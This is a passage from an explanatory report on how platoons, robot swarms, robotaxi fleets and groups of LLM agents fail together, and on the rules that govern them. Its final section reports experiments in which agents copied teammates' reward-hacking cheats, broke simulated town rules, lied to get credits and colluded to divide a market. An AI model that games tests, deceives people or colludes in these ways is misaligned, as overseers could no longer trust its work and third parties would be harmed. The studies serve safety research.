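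At position 18, each sensor has a 20 per cent chance of reading 20. If n robots have sensors, the chance that at least one gives the signal too early is

1 − 0.8ⁿ

If each robot independently has a 20 per cent chance of signalling too early, the chance that at least one does is 79 per cent for seven robots and 99 per cent for twenty. Lomuscio and Pirovano likewise found with their program that, in the worst case, a robot without a sensor is more likely to stop in the wrong place when more of the other robots have sensors. The risk grows because a single early signal is enough to stop every robot, even though the sensors are no worse in a large group.

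To cover swarms of every size, the program tracks a few robots exactly. For the rest, it records only which states contain at least one robot, not how many each contains. This keeps the model finite but lets it include behaviour that no real swarm could produce. If the probability of failure in this simplified model stays within a set limit, it also does so in every swarm above a certain size, and the program checks smaller swarms separately. If the model exceeds the limit, the program may be unable to tell whether real swarms do too. In a foraging example, it proved that the chance of food reaching the nest in fewer than eight steps is at most 75 per cent for any number of robots, but could not determine whether it is at most 50 per cent.

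### Two robots that both take charge

*Substrate-Timing-Independence for Meta-State Stability of Distributed Robotic Swarms* (Limsila, Sharma and Garcia, 2025) follows a design flaw from a formal model to real robots. Three robots wander until one detects an object. That robot plans a path for each member of the group, and together they carry the object to its destination. The design assumes that only one robot detects the object at a time. If two detect it at once, both take charge, and the group enters an illegal collective state, a combination of individual states that the design doesn't allow. Testing one robot alone can't produce this state because it involves at least two robots.

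The researchers described the robots in Communicating Sequential Processes, a mathematical notation for programs that exchange messages. Their method searches the possible sequences of events, whatever the timing, for those that can lock the group. It then adds a step in which the robots agree on a leader. Each robot has a place in a shared priority order, and the leader waits for the others to acknowledge it before sending out the paths.

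Before the correction, the group reached illegal states in simulation and on physical robots. Afterwards, the researchers observed none in either. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because they had chosen a swarm with a known flaw and do not report how many runs they made. They also did not test what happens when a robot fails during the agreement. The robot in charge waits for every acknowledgement, so one that doesn't reply might hold up the whole group.

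Engineers can also start from the group's task and generate the individual controllers from it. *Verifiable Control of Robotic Swarm from High-level Specifications* (Chen, Moarref and Kress-Gazit, 2018) does this for tasks such as gathering in two regions at once while keeping a third empty. The software produces a plan for each subgroup and adds points where the subgroups must wait for one another. A safety filter then guarantees that the robots do not collide, but the paper offers only ways to reduce deadlock.

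### How much can a sample cover?

Without a proof, a tester has to try groups and hope that they are representative. If a line of ten cars can contain any of five models in each position, there are

5¹⁰ = 9,765,625

possible orderings. At ten minutes each, testing them all would take 186 years of driving day and night. If each model also has four gap settings, there are 20 variants and about ten trillion orderings.

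A partial proof can greatly reduce the testing needed. If engineers can show that the order of the cars makes no difference, only the number of cars of each model matters, which leaves 1,001 mixes to test, or about a week of driving. If every model meets the conditions for multiplying gains, five tests are enough. The track tests in Hungary found no consistent effect of order, but they covered only a few of the possible orders.

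Testing a random sample can put a limit on how common failures are likely to be, but it can't rule them out. If 3,000 randomly chosen orderings all pass, a tester can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about one in a thousand of all orderings would fail. Even then, more than 9,000 orderings could fail.

Some orderings are also more common than others in real traffic. If one model makes up 40 per cent of the cars, the chance that ten in a row are all of that model is about 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 10 million if all five models are equally common. On a motorway that carries 100,000 groups of ten cars a day, about ten of those groups would consist entirely of the 40 per cent model. A sample should therefore reflect the mix of cars on the road, with extra tests of combinations that engineers have reason to fear, such as long lines of the model with the highest gain.

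### When to trust a simulator

A simulator can try far more groups than a test track can. At one second per run, 100 computers could test all 9.8 million orderings in just over a day. They can also simulate emergencies that would be too dangerous to stage. But if the simulated cars all share the same error, more runs won't correct it.

A model that describes one car well may still be too inaccurate to predict how a line of cars behaves. If the model's gain for each car is 2 per cent too low, the swing it predicts after fifty cars is only about a third of the real one. The model fitted to the American sedans made an error of this kind and wrongly predicted that the last car's ACC would stay on.

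The simulator therefore has to be tested against data from whole groups, including groups that nobody used to build it. The test should compare the quantity that the safety decision depends on, such as the smallest gap or the longest standstill, because a simulator can get the average right and the extremes wrong. It should also include known failures. If a simulator can't reproduce a jam that occurred on the track, its jam-free runs are weak evidence. The simulations of crowded Alphabots largely passed such a comparison with real groups.

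Variation in delays matters as well as the average delay. In the swarm of Limsila and colleagues, moving from object detection to the agreement step took 0.07 milliseconds in simulation, give or take 0.02. On the physical robots it took about 1.6 seconds, give or take 1.4. The uncorrected swarm reached illegal states more often on the physical robots, which the researchers attribute to this greater variation. A simulator with the right average delay but too little variation could make such a failure look rare. Testers can compensate by varying the simulated delays more widely than they expect in practice, though some of the failures they find may never occur on real robots.

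## What do present rules demand of platoons, fleets and swarms?

Hardly any law requires the group tests and proofs described above. Regulators mostly approve cars one model at a time. California now has some powers over whole robotaxi fleets, and a law that takes effect in 2028 will add duties about remote assistance. The most detailed process for robot swarms is voluntary.

### Standards for cruise control

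The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes a voluntary standard for ACC, ISO 15622. The third edition, *Intelligent transport systems* (2018), describes the goal of ACC as reducing the driver's workload. Its table of contents lists tests of whether a car can stop automatically behind another, detect a target at sufficient range, pick out the right target and follow it round a curve. None of these tests compares the follower's change of speed with that of the car ahead, so a car with a gain of 1.2 could pass them all.

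A second standard, ISO 20035, *Intelligent transport systems* (2019), covers cooperative ACC, in which cars also receive radio messages from one another or from the roadside. Its introduction names "significant damping of traffic flow disturbances" as a benefit. But the listed tests concern communication range, accuracy in identifying lanes and distances, operating modes, set speed and gap. A manufacturer can pass them by showing that the radio link and the controls work, without measuring the damping. ISO reviewed the standard in 2024 and left it in force.

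National standards bodies are voting on a fourth edition of the ACC standard. The summary of the draft, ISO's *Intelligent transport systems*, gives almost the same scope as the 2018 edition. The revision would be a convenient time to add a string-stability test.

### UN rules and European approval

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Under one of the two texts, UN Regulation No. 185, countries approve vehicles and recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months.

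Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* explains that the central requirement is that an automated driving system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". The other text is a Global Technical Regulation. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, it requires manufacturers to have a safety management system, tests in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, a safety case (an assurance case about safety), and monitoring of vehicles in use.

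A comparison with one human driver works better for collisions than for traffic. Competent drivers also produce stop-and-go waves, so a car could match them and still amplify a disturbance. No human driver queues with hundreds of others for permission to cross a junction, so an auditor can't use the comparison to set a limit on such a queue. A manufacturer can still address these hazards in its safety case, and a good auditor would ask about them.

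Two older UN regulations, 157 on automated lane keeping and 171 on driver assistance, also provide for approval by vehicle type. The Council of the European Union listed both among the texts that the June meeting might amend.

EU type approval also works model by model. It cannot have required string stability at every gap setting in 2019, because platoons of ordinary commercial cars amplified disturbances at short gaps in the Hungarian track tests.

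### Should string stability be a requirement?

Ciuffo and colleagues at the Joint Research Centre, who ran those tests, argue that future systems should be required to be string stable. The main reason is the near misses on the hilly track, which put the cars at the back most at risk. Regulators often step in when a product harms people other than its buyer, as with exhaust fumes.

A workable rule would have to specify the test's gap settings, speeds and disturbances. All seven 2018 models that Gunter and colleagues tested would fail, even at their longest gap setting, if the rule required a gain of at most 1 at every frequency. Under a rule that covered only one frequency, a manufacturer could tune the car for that frequency and let it amplify others.

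One objection is cost. The test is fairly cheap, but changing the car may be expensive if it needs faster sensors or a radio, and much cheaper if new software is enough. Outsiders cannot easily estimate the cost of the change without access to the control software.

Longer gaps would be the simplest way to comply, but they take up road space. Suppose cars 5 metres long travel at 30 metres per second with a headway of 1.1 seconds. Each takes up 38 metres, and a full lane carries about 2,840 cars an hour. If a rule made a fifth of them keep 2 seconds instead, the average space per car would rise to 43.4 metres and the flow would fall by 12 per cent, to about 2,490 cars an hour. The loss would be larger if more drivers used ACC. But this calculation assumes steady traffic, and in the Hungarian tests flow was higher with medium gaps than with short ones during the recovery from a large slowdown.

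Drivers who dislike longer gaps may also switch ACC off, and then neither they nor the traffic behind would benefit from the rule.

Regulators could begin by requiring manufacturers to measure and publish the gain at each gap setting. This would not reduce road capacity, and would give road authorities the figures they need to decide whether a limit is worthwhile.

### California's powers over a fleet

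Two California agencies regulate robotaxis. The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) permits the vehicles to use public roads, and the Public Utilities Commission licenses companies to carry passengers.

Under its 2018 rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit when a company broke them. After Cruise's cars blocked emergency responders in August 2023, the DMV instead persuaded the company to halve its fleet. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that the new rules give the DMV formal power to reduce the number of cars a company runs each day in a given area. The DMV can also restrict the hours, places, types of road or weather in which the cars drive, or require a person in the car. To have a restriction lifted, the company submits data on how it has corrected the problem.

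The California DMV adopted these rules on 28 April 2026, four months after the San Francisco blackout, but they were mostly not a response to it. The DMV had published a first draft in August 2024, and according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*, only the last round of changes, in January and February 2026, came after the blackout.

A cap on fleet size directly limits failures that grow with the fleet. In the earlier example with 40 remote assistants, the DMV could prevent the backlog by limiting the fleet to about 200 cars, but it would need to know how many assistants the company has and how often each car requests help in a blackout. The rules describe the cap as a means of enforcement and do not require the DMV to work out a safe number before a fleet grows.

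Manufacturers must also test over a minimum distance before they can deploy a robotaxi. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists 50,000 miles at each phase for light vehicles. A company could reach that total with a few cars that never encounter each other.

The safety case has more room for group hazards. Under California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, it must describe what triggers a request for remote assistance, how long the answer takes, and the average and maximum communication delays. Its description of how the company will use the cars may include the expected fleet size. An examiner could combine these figures to estimate a backlog, as in the example, although the safety case need not include that calculation. The DMV left the method open because it found no single safety standard for automated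 driving systems.

### Orders to leave an area

Emergency officials in California can send a robotaxi company a geofencing message, which defines an area that its cars must leave or avoid. The company has two minutes to pass the instruction to its fleet. A 2024 law, Assembly Bill 1777, created this power, and the DMV wrote it into the new rules. A company that disobeys risks having its permit restricted or suspended.

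The two-minute limit applies to the instruction, and the law sets no deadline for the last car to leave. If 100 robotaxis have to leave a district by two streets, and each street can take one of them every ten seconds, the last car leaves after more than eight minutes, even if nothing blocks the way. A certificate for a fleet could include such an evacuation test, with other traffic trying to leave at the same time. The order also works only on cars that can still move, so it would not clear a street where cars are stopped waiting for a remote assistant.

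### Thirty seconds for whom?

During the blackout, emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to have cars moved, and one waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly paper. Since 1 July 2026, companies have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds, and the person answering must know where the cars are and what they are doing. Each car must also have a voice link that lets police and firefighters next to it reach someone just as quickly.

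SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, objected that companies only certify in their permit applications that they will meet this standard. It wanted the DMV to collect regular data on how long emergency workers actually wait. That seems reasonable, because the answering time on an ordinary night is a poor guide to the answering time when hundreds of cars have stopped.

The 30-second rule also covers only requests for help from emergency workers, but the queue that held up Waymo's fleet consisted of requests from the cars. A company could answer every emergency worker immediately and still leave its cars waiting half an hour for permission to cross a junction.

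### What the new reports would count

The DMV used to learn of stranded cars mainly from social media and the news. Companies must now report each immobilisation, how long it lasted and whether the car blocked emergency workers. They must also say whether several cars from the same manufacturer were immobilised at once.

However, the definition leaves out most of what happened in the blackout. A stop counts as an immobilisation only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it, either at the scene or remotely. A remote assistant who gives advice is not a remote driver. Of the 1,593 long stops that Waymo recorded, over 96 per cent ended when the car drove on autonomously. Those stops would probably not count, so the DMV might have received about 60 reports.

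Each report on simultaneous stops also covers only one manufacturer. If cars from two companies block each other, the DMV has to match the companies' reports by time and place.

Companies that are still testing must also report hard braking on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. An event counts if the car brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second. These reports can reveal near misses, but a wave of gentle braking can grow along a line of cars without any of them crossing that threshold.

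### Remote assistance from 2028

Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reported that the blackout had renewed calls for stricter regulation. California's governor signed the most relevant law, Senate Bill 1246, on 30 September 2026, and its new duties begin on 1 July 2028. Two requirements in the text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026), bear on the queue.

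- The company must secure enough communications capacity for the maximum number of remote sessions that could take place at once.
- It must have enough staff to respond immediately to all calls or incidents for which their support is requested. The only exception is a wider telecommunications failure outside its control.

The company identifies the maximum itself, through its design, hazard analysis and capacity planning, so the figure depends on which hazards it considers. In the earlier example, 27 assistants are busy on an ordinary day, but a blackout would require 160. A company that left blackouts out of its analysis could set a maximum far below 160. A regulator would have to check the assumptions as well as the figure.

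If the staffing duty covers the cars' own requests, as its wording suggests, the company in the example could comply either by employing four times as many assistants, most of whom would have little to do on a normal day, or by designing cars that request help less often. Waymo has already taken the second approach for dark traffic signals. The exception may matter a great deal, though, because a large power cut can also disable mobile phone masts.

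The law also defines a fleetwide failure as an event "arising from shared software, communications, navigation, or a shared operational system" that immobilises many of a manufacturer's cars in one place, or is likely to. When one occurs, the company must immediately tell the local authorities where the affected cars are, and send technicians to those it cannot recover remotely. The definition fits common-cause failures such as the one that probably stopped the cars in Wuhan. An overloaded remote-assistance centre should also qualify, since it is a shared operational system. It is less clear that the definition covers a deadlock in which every car and every shared system works as designed.

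By the same date, the DMV must set guidelines for how fast technicians should reach a stranded car. It has to consider the size and concentration of the local fleet, and whether the company has enough technicians to handle several incidents at once. Companies will also have to keep records of obstructions and fleetwide failures, which might fill the gap in the immobilisation reports.

A court can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each car that obstructs emergency work for more than 30 minutes after an official asks for a technician. The maximum total penalty rises in proportion to the number of cars, though the harm may rise faster.

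The Public Utilities Commission has been slower to take up group failures. *Track 1A Decision* (Baker, 2026), a proposal by one of its commissioners, covers exemptions, the reinstatement of suspended permits, disclosure of where and when the cars operate, airports, and vehicles built without driver controls, but not remote-assistance capacity. The proposal has no legal effect unless the commission votes for it.

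### China's permit freeze

After the Wuhan stoppage, China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits for several months. San Vicente (2026) reported on 23 July that the suspension had ended (*La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Momenta, another Chinese developer, then received a licence to test in Shenzhen (Tessier, 2026, *Robotaxis en Chine*). By late October the carmaker Xpeng could carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou (China Economic Review, 2026, *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng*).

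Baidu's own service in Wuhan was suspended from 1 April. On 3 August, the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reported that people could again call Baidu's cars in three districts. A month later, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that the reopened areas were on the outskirts, away from the busiest streets. Some users there still waited a long time without getting a car.

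A permit freeze keeps the number of companies and cities from growing while officials investigate. It does not affect cars that already have permits, and it holds back companies whose systems may not share the fault. It is most useful if the investigation produces findings that others can apply. Wuhan's transport bureau said in April that it would publish the results. By early September, Baidu had not disclosed the cause or what it had changed, so other operators could not check whether their own cars had the same weakness.

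### One pilot, many drones

Aviation rules are traditionally written for one pilot per aircraft. In the United States, section 107.35 of the federal rules for small drones forbids a person from piloting more than one at a time. A company that wants to fly a drone show needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration, and to get one it must describe the operation and explain why it would be safe.

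A waiver is closer to a population certificate than approval of a single drone is, because it concerns a particular operator and a described use. Its value depends on how well the application covers the group. The Melbourne and Orlando accidents suggest that an official could ask how the crew would stop the whole show in strong wind, whether the drones can all come back at once, and who checks that every flight path has been loaded.

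### Assuring a swarm

AERoS, a process proposed by Abeywickrama and Wilson, aims to assure the behaviour of the swarm as a whole. It adapts a method for assuring machine learning and has six stages, each of which adds evidence to an assurance case. For their cloakroom robots, the stages work roughly as follows.

1. Engineers define the scope, including the venue, the robots' task and the hazards, such as collisions with visitors and blocked paths.
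2. They turn the hazards into measurable requirements. Some apply to each robot, such as moving at least every 100 seconds, and others to the group, such as a limit on how many robots may stand still.
3. They decide what data they need to design and test the behaviour. For a cloakroom, this could include runs with different crowds and with faulty robots.
4. They choose the rules for the individual robots and examine whether these produce the intended behaviour in the group.
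5. They verify the swarm against the requirements from the second stage.
6. They put the swarm into the venue and monitor whether it behaves as it did in the tests.

The second stage includes a pass mark for the group, which the car rules lack. The swarm fails if too many robots stand still, even if each robot has a good reason to wait. The engineers still have to choose that limit themselves, and a limit that suits a quiet evening may be too lax when a concert ends and many people want their coats at once. The evidence applies only to swarms like those tested, so an operator who doubles the number of robots would need to return at least to the verification stage, because crowding can cause a sudden collapse.

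*A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) is a shorter aid, with ten questions for people who plan to deploy a swarm. A checklist can help a team remember to consider the group as a whole, but the team still needs evidence for its answers, which a process such as AERoS is meant to collect. Neither the checklist nor AERoS is required by law.

### What each regime certifies

The table shows the main object of each regime. "Interaction" means that the regime sets a requirement for how the members affect one another.

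| Regime | Main object | Requirement at group level |
|---|---|---|
| ISO standards for ACC and cooperative ACC | Unit | No string-stability test among those listed |
| UN Regulation 185 (not yet in force) | Unit, with an audit of the manufacturer | Depends on what the safety case covers |
| EU type approval | Unit | Did not ensure string stability in the cars tested in 2019 |
| California DMV rules, 2026 | Unit and operator, with powers over the fleet | Caps on numbers, geofencing, reports of simultaneous immobilisations |
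| California Senate Bill 1246, from July 2028 | Operator and fleet | Capacity for simultaneous remote sessions, which covers one form of interaction |
| China's robotaxi permits | Operator | Freeze on new permits after Wuhan |
| US waivers for flying several drones | Operator and a described operation | Justification that the operation is safe |
| AERoS (voluntary) | Swarm and interaction | Measurable limits on the behaviour of the whole swarm |

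## Do groups of AI agents fail in the same ways?

Groups of AI agents fail in some of the same ways. In experiments, LLM agents have blocked one another over shared resources, and their orders in a simulated supply chain have swung more widely at each stage, much as changes in speed grow from one vehicle to the next in a platoon. The agents have also copied one another's cheating, which has no counterpart in a platoon. Most of the evidence dates from 2026 and comes from laboratories, so it is a weak basis for estimating how often groups of agents fail in everyday use.

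### Errors along a chain of agents

Developers can arrange agents in a chain, so that one agent's output becomes the next one's input. Maloyan (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, models how failures accumulate in such a chain. If each agent returns a wrong result with probability V, a chain of d agents returns a wrong result with probability

1 − (1 − V)^d

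If V is 2 per cent, this is about 33 per cent for 20 agents and 87 per cent for 100. Maloyan defined V for agents under attack, but the same arithmetic applies to ordinary mistakes.

The formula assumes that errors are independent, that every agent has the same V, and that no agent repairs an earlier error. Maloyan calls it a coarse upper bound. Agents built on the same model tend to share weaknesses. If all 20 always failed on the same inputs, the chain would fail only 2 per cent of the time.

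The assumption about repair matters more in long chains. In the chain that *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) models, each agent reads the original request and everything earlier agents wrote, so it can either build on a false statement or correct it. Suppose each agent repairs an inherited error with probability r. In a long chain, the chance of a wrong result then levels off at V/(V + r):

| Chance of repairing an inherited error | Wrong result after 20 agents | Wrong result after 100 agents |
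|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 87% |
| 5% | 22% | 29% |
| 30% | 6% | 6% |

Agents may not correct many of their own errors. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an analysis of 2,518 recorded runs, in which agents seldom noticed their errors and often could not recover after the first one. Fan, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, are more optimistic about sequences of tool calls. They proved that distortion in their model grows in proportion to the number of calls, and they estimate that returning to reliable information about every nine steps keeps it under control. Disturbances in a string unstable platoon, by contrast, grow exponentially.

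When independent errors accumulate in a chain of agents, each agent that makes a mistake would also have made it alone. This is the same problem as a single faulty member, except that more members can be faulty, so it is not an interaction failure.

### Orders that swing more at every stage

The Beer Game, a classroom exercise from the 1960s, resembles a platoon more closely. A retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory each decide every week how much to order from the next stage up. Only the retailer knows what customers buy, and shipments typically take two weeks.

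Suppose the retailer aims to keep two weeks of sales in stock. Customers usually buy 10 crates a week, and this week they buy 12. The retailer must replace those 12 and add 4 to its stock, so it orders 16, which is 6 more than usual. A wholesaler with the same rule then orders 18 more than usual, and a distributor 54 more. Each business is trying to restore two weeks of stock, just as a car with a fixed gap brakes harder than the car ahead to restore its distance.

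This growth is called the bullwhip effect. *AIM-Bench* (2025) measures it by dividing the variability of demand at one stage by that at the stage before, so a ratio above 1 means amplification, like a gain above 1. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) found clear amplification in teams whose agents all used the same LLM, although their orders varied much less than human players' orders in earlier studies. Sharing information between the stages reduced the variation in all four configurations tested, as broadcasting the leader's motion does in a platoon.

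In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) had LLM agents play the same game repeatedly with identical customer demand. The agents' orders still differed from run to run, and the differences grew from the retailer to the factory and from week to week. In the best configuration, the agents' average costs were up to 80 per cent lower than those of student teams, but a low average can still include occasional very expensive runs.

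Asking a model repeatedly and combining the answers did not remove the instability, which suggests that much of it comes from how the model decides rather than from random variation in its answers. Of the remedies tested, training the agents with a reward for the performance of the whole chain worked best. A simple budget limit, which is a kind of safety filter, also helped because it blocked the huge orders that agents placed after running out of stock.

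### Corrections that arrive too late

A group may include a verifier, an agent that checks the others' claims and sends back corrections. Checking takes time, so a correction may refer to a claim the others have already changed. *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Itkin, 2026) analyses when such corrections make a group less stable.

The model treats each agent's belief as a number with some error. In each round the agents move towards their neighbours' beliefs, and the verifier subtracts a fraction β of the error it observed δ rounds earlier. Without the neighbours, the rule is

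new error = current error − β × (error δ rounds ago)

With no delay, a β of 1 removes the error at once. With a delay of two rounds, a β of 1 turns a steady error of 1 into 0, −1, −2, −2, −1, 1, 3, 4 and so on, in growing swings, because the verifier keeps correcting an error that has already gone. With a β of 0.3, the error slightly overshoots zero and then dies away.

The error dies out only if β is positive and below

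2 sin(π / (4δ + 2))

The limit is 2 without delay, 1 with a delay of one round, 0.618 with two rounds and 0.285 with five. A verifier that takes five rounds can correct little more than a quarter of the error at a time. If messages between the agents arrive as late as the corrections, the combined strength of messages and corrections must stay below the limit.

Itkin tested part of this on six open models from four developers. Groups of agents estimated the answers to eight numerical questions. Outside code calculated each correction from the true answer, and the agents had instructions to follow it. With a β of 0.5 and a delay of five rounds, which is above the limit, the group's average swung clearly to both sides of the true answer in 58 to 100 per cent of runs, depending on the model. Without delay, this happened in at most 4 per cent of runs. The agents therefore reproduced an instability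 that was already in the code. The test does not show that a verifier writing its own corrections would follow the same rule.

A more realistic study was inconclusive. Three agents discussed 400 factual questions with four fixed peers that were always wrong, while another copy of the same model acted as verifier. Itkin could not tell whether a delay of five rounds made the swings in factual error larger or smaller, mainly because the agents often declined to answer. Itkin also found that the delays in earlier experiments had been mislabelled, and withdrew one interpretation of those experiments. The threshold is exact for the equation, but nobody has measured it for agents that check facts in the ordinary way.

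### Agents that wait for each other

Evidence of deadlock is more direct. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses the Dining Philosophers puzzle, in which five agents sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. An agent needs both adjacent forks to eat, so if all five take the fork on their left at the same moment, nobody can eat. An agent alone would pick up both forks, so this deadlock passes the separation test.

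When the agents moved simultaneously without exchanging messages, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25 per cent of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55, Grok 4.1 in 70, Llama 4 Maverick in 77 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90. Agents that chose moves at random deadlocked in only 13 per cent. Each model played 20 or 30 games, too few to distinguish GPT-5.2 from the random agents.

The benchmark counts a deadlock as soon as all the forks are taken and no agent has two, even though an agent could still put one down. It also counts a game as deadlocked if the agents have not all eaten enough after 30 turns, which could include livelock, where agents endlessly pick up and release forks. Claude Opus 4.5 failed in 60 per cent of games even when the agents took turns, because it chose to wait too often.

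Several changes helped Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model with the most deadlocks:

| Change | Games with a deadlock |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| One round of messages before each move | 87% |
| Three rounds of messages before each move | 0% |
| Even-numbered agents take the right fork first, the others the left | 0% |
| Agents sometimes wait a turn or two before taking a fork | 0% |
| Ten agents instead of five | 10% |

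As with the robots, the remedies work by making the agents behave differently from one another. One round of messages was probably not enough for them to agree on who would give way. The result for ten agents is the opposite of what happens in a crowded swarm. A likely reason is that ten agents less often all hold exactly one fork at once.

Hasan and BusiReddyGari conclude that the protocol, not the model's capability, determines whether agents deadlock. The protocol clearly matters a great deal, but models using the same protocol ranged from 25 to 90 per cent, so the choice of model may matter too.

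### Cheating that spreads

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied a failure in which agents change one another's behaviour. Reward hacking means getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. In 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents, each agent had to write a program that passed a set of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer. The instructions forbade tailoring the program to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task.

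Seven per cent of the agents that worked alone cheated. Agents in teams could read a record of their teammates' programs, each automatically labelled as accepted or rejected. After seeing an accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent of agents cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then kept the cheat the same but changed its label to state that an audit had reversed the acceptance, which lowered copying from 96 to 68 per cent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record cheated anyway. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, but the record also gives them a program that passes the tests, which may be why rejection protects so poorly against further cheating.

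To test larger groups, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw its six neighbours' latest programs, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. In the first round after its cheat appeared, 11 per cent of the agents cheated, and three rounds later 30 per cent did. The cheating rate was 44 per cent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 per cent among the rest. But the cheating did not carry over to a second problem, on which all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

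An agent that cheats breaks its own specification, so this is not an interaction failure as defined earlier. But testing each agent alone would mostly have missed the problem. A car with a gain of 0.95 keeps that gain when it follows a car with a gain of 1.2, whereas an agent that is safe on its own may become unsafe after reading a teammate's work.

The size of the effect may be specific to these tasks, in which a correct program always failed a test. One model also accounted for about 80 per cent of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. But Vaid notes that Hu and colleagues (2026) found an earlier Claude model copying cheats far more often than a GPT model, so a model that resists copying in one setting may not resist it in another.

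### The same model in different company

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) studied more varied behaviour over longer periods. It placed ten agents in each of five simulated towns for 15 days. The rules forbade theft, violence and arson, but the agents could still commit all three. Four towns used a single model each, and the fifth mixed all four. The table shows the share of each model's actions that broke the rules.

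| Model | Town with only this model | Mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 4.6% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 0.04% |

Akkil and colleagues suggest that agents adapt to the norms of those around them, good or bad. Grok's rate dropped sharply, but only three Grok agents lived in the mixed town, and one of them committed nine of their ten violations. The Grok town also died out within four days, so the two rates come from very different periods. The increase for Claude consists of three violations by one agent. Rates among the three Gemini agents in the mixed town ranged from 0.6 to 7.8 per cent, so an agent's history seems to matter as well as its model.

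All ten agents survived in the Claude and Gemini towns, and none did in the other two. If each agent in the mixed town had fared as its model did in its own town, five would have survived, but only three did. These figures come from one representative run per town. Akkil and colleagues ran each town several times and saw the same broad outcomes, but they present the comparisons as illustrations, not proof of cause. Vaid's experiments changed one thing at a time, so they are stronger evidence that the other agents in a group affect how an agent behaves.

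A low violation rate can also hide other problems. The Claude town had no theft, violence or arson, but it had the most confirmed deception. In 18 cases, an agent asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none.

### Failures that depend on goals

The best-known catalogue of what can go wrong among AI agents is *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, by Hammond and colleagues (2025). According to *Agentic Microphysics*, by Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues (2026), the catalogue distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion, and adds risk factors such as network effects and unequal information.

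The failures of cars and robots in the earlier sections are mostly miscoordination, since the machines have compatible goals but get in one another's way. Agents collude when they cooperate to gain at someone else's expense. Pierucci and colleagues cite an experiment in which LLM agents learned to divide a simulated market between them and earn more than they would have by competing, without being told to collude. The cheating that Vaid observed does not fit neatly into any of the three groups, because the agents neither opposed one another nor needed to cooperate.

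*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) concentrates on harm to large parts of society. It develops scenarios for an electricity grid and a welfare system in which, for example, trading agents all follow the same trend or agents gradually begin to score citizens. These scenarios show possible dangers but not how likely they are.

Testing lags behind these lists. Li, Fung and colleagues (2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, which treats multi-agent risk as one of ten categories. They argue that single-agent tests cannot predict collusion or cascading failures. Even among single-agent tests, they found no sign of consistent model rankings when they ran 12 models on four benchmarks.

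### Which physical results carry over

A car's motion follows known mechanics and its controller responds to a few measurements, but an LLM agent has no fixed equation of motion. The same prompt can lead to different actions, and a small change in wording can greatly change what the agent does. In Vaid's experiments, agents with no teammates' work to read cheated in 30 of 68 cases when the instructions explained how programs were accepted, and in 4 of 68 when they didn't. The explanation also told the agents what the grader would reward, so it changed their incentives as well as the wording.

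What agents see on one problem can also affect how they behave on the next. Agents that had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem in 70 per cent of cases if they stayed in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39 per cent. Some agents also keep learning through further training, so a measurement of their behaviour may be wrong a few months later.

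AI agents also differ in sending free-form messages, which have no single measurable size as a change of speed does. Their membership can also change in unusual ways. Agents in Emergence World could vote to create new members, and those in the mixed town tried to, but no new agent appeared.

The table shows which earlier results depend on mechanics and which need only feedback, delay or shared rules.

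| Result for cars or robots | What it relies on | Does it apply to LLM agents? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact headway needed for string stability | A known, linear response | No |
| Fixed spacing always amplifies something | The mechanics of cars and what they can measure | No |
| Gains of at most 1 stop a disturbance from growing | The same signal at every stage and a constant response | At most as a rough guide, where agents exchange numbers such as orders |
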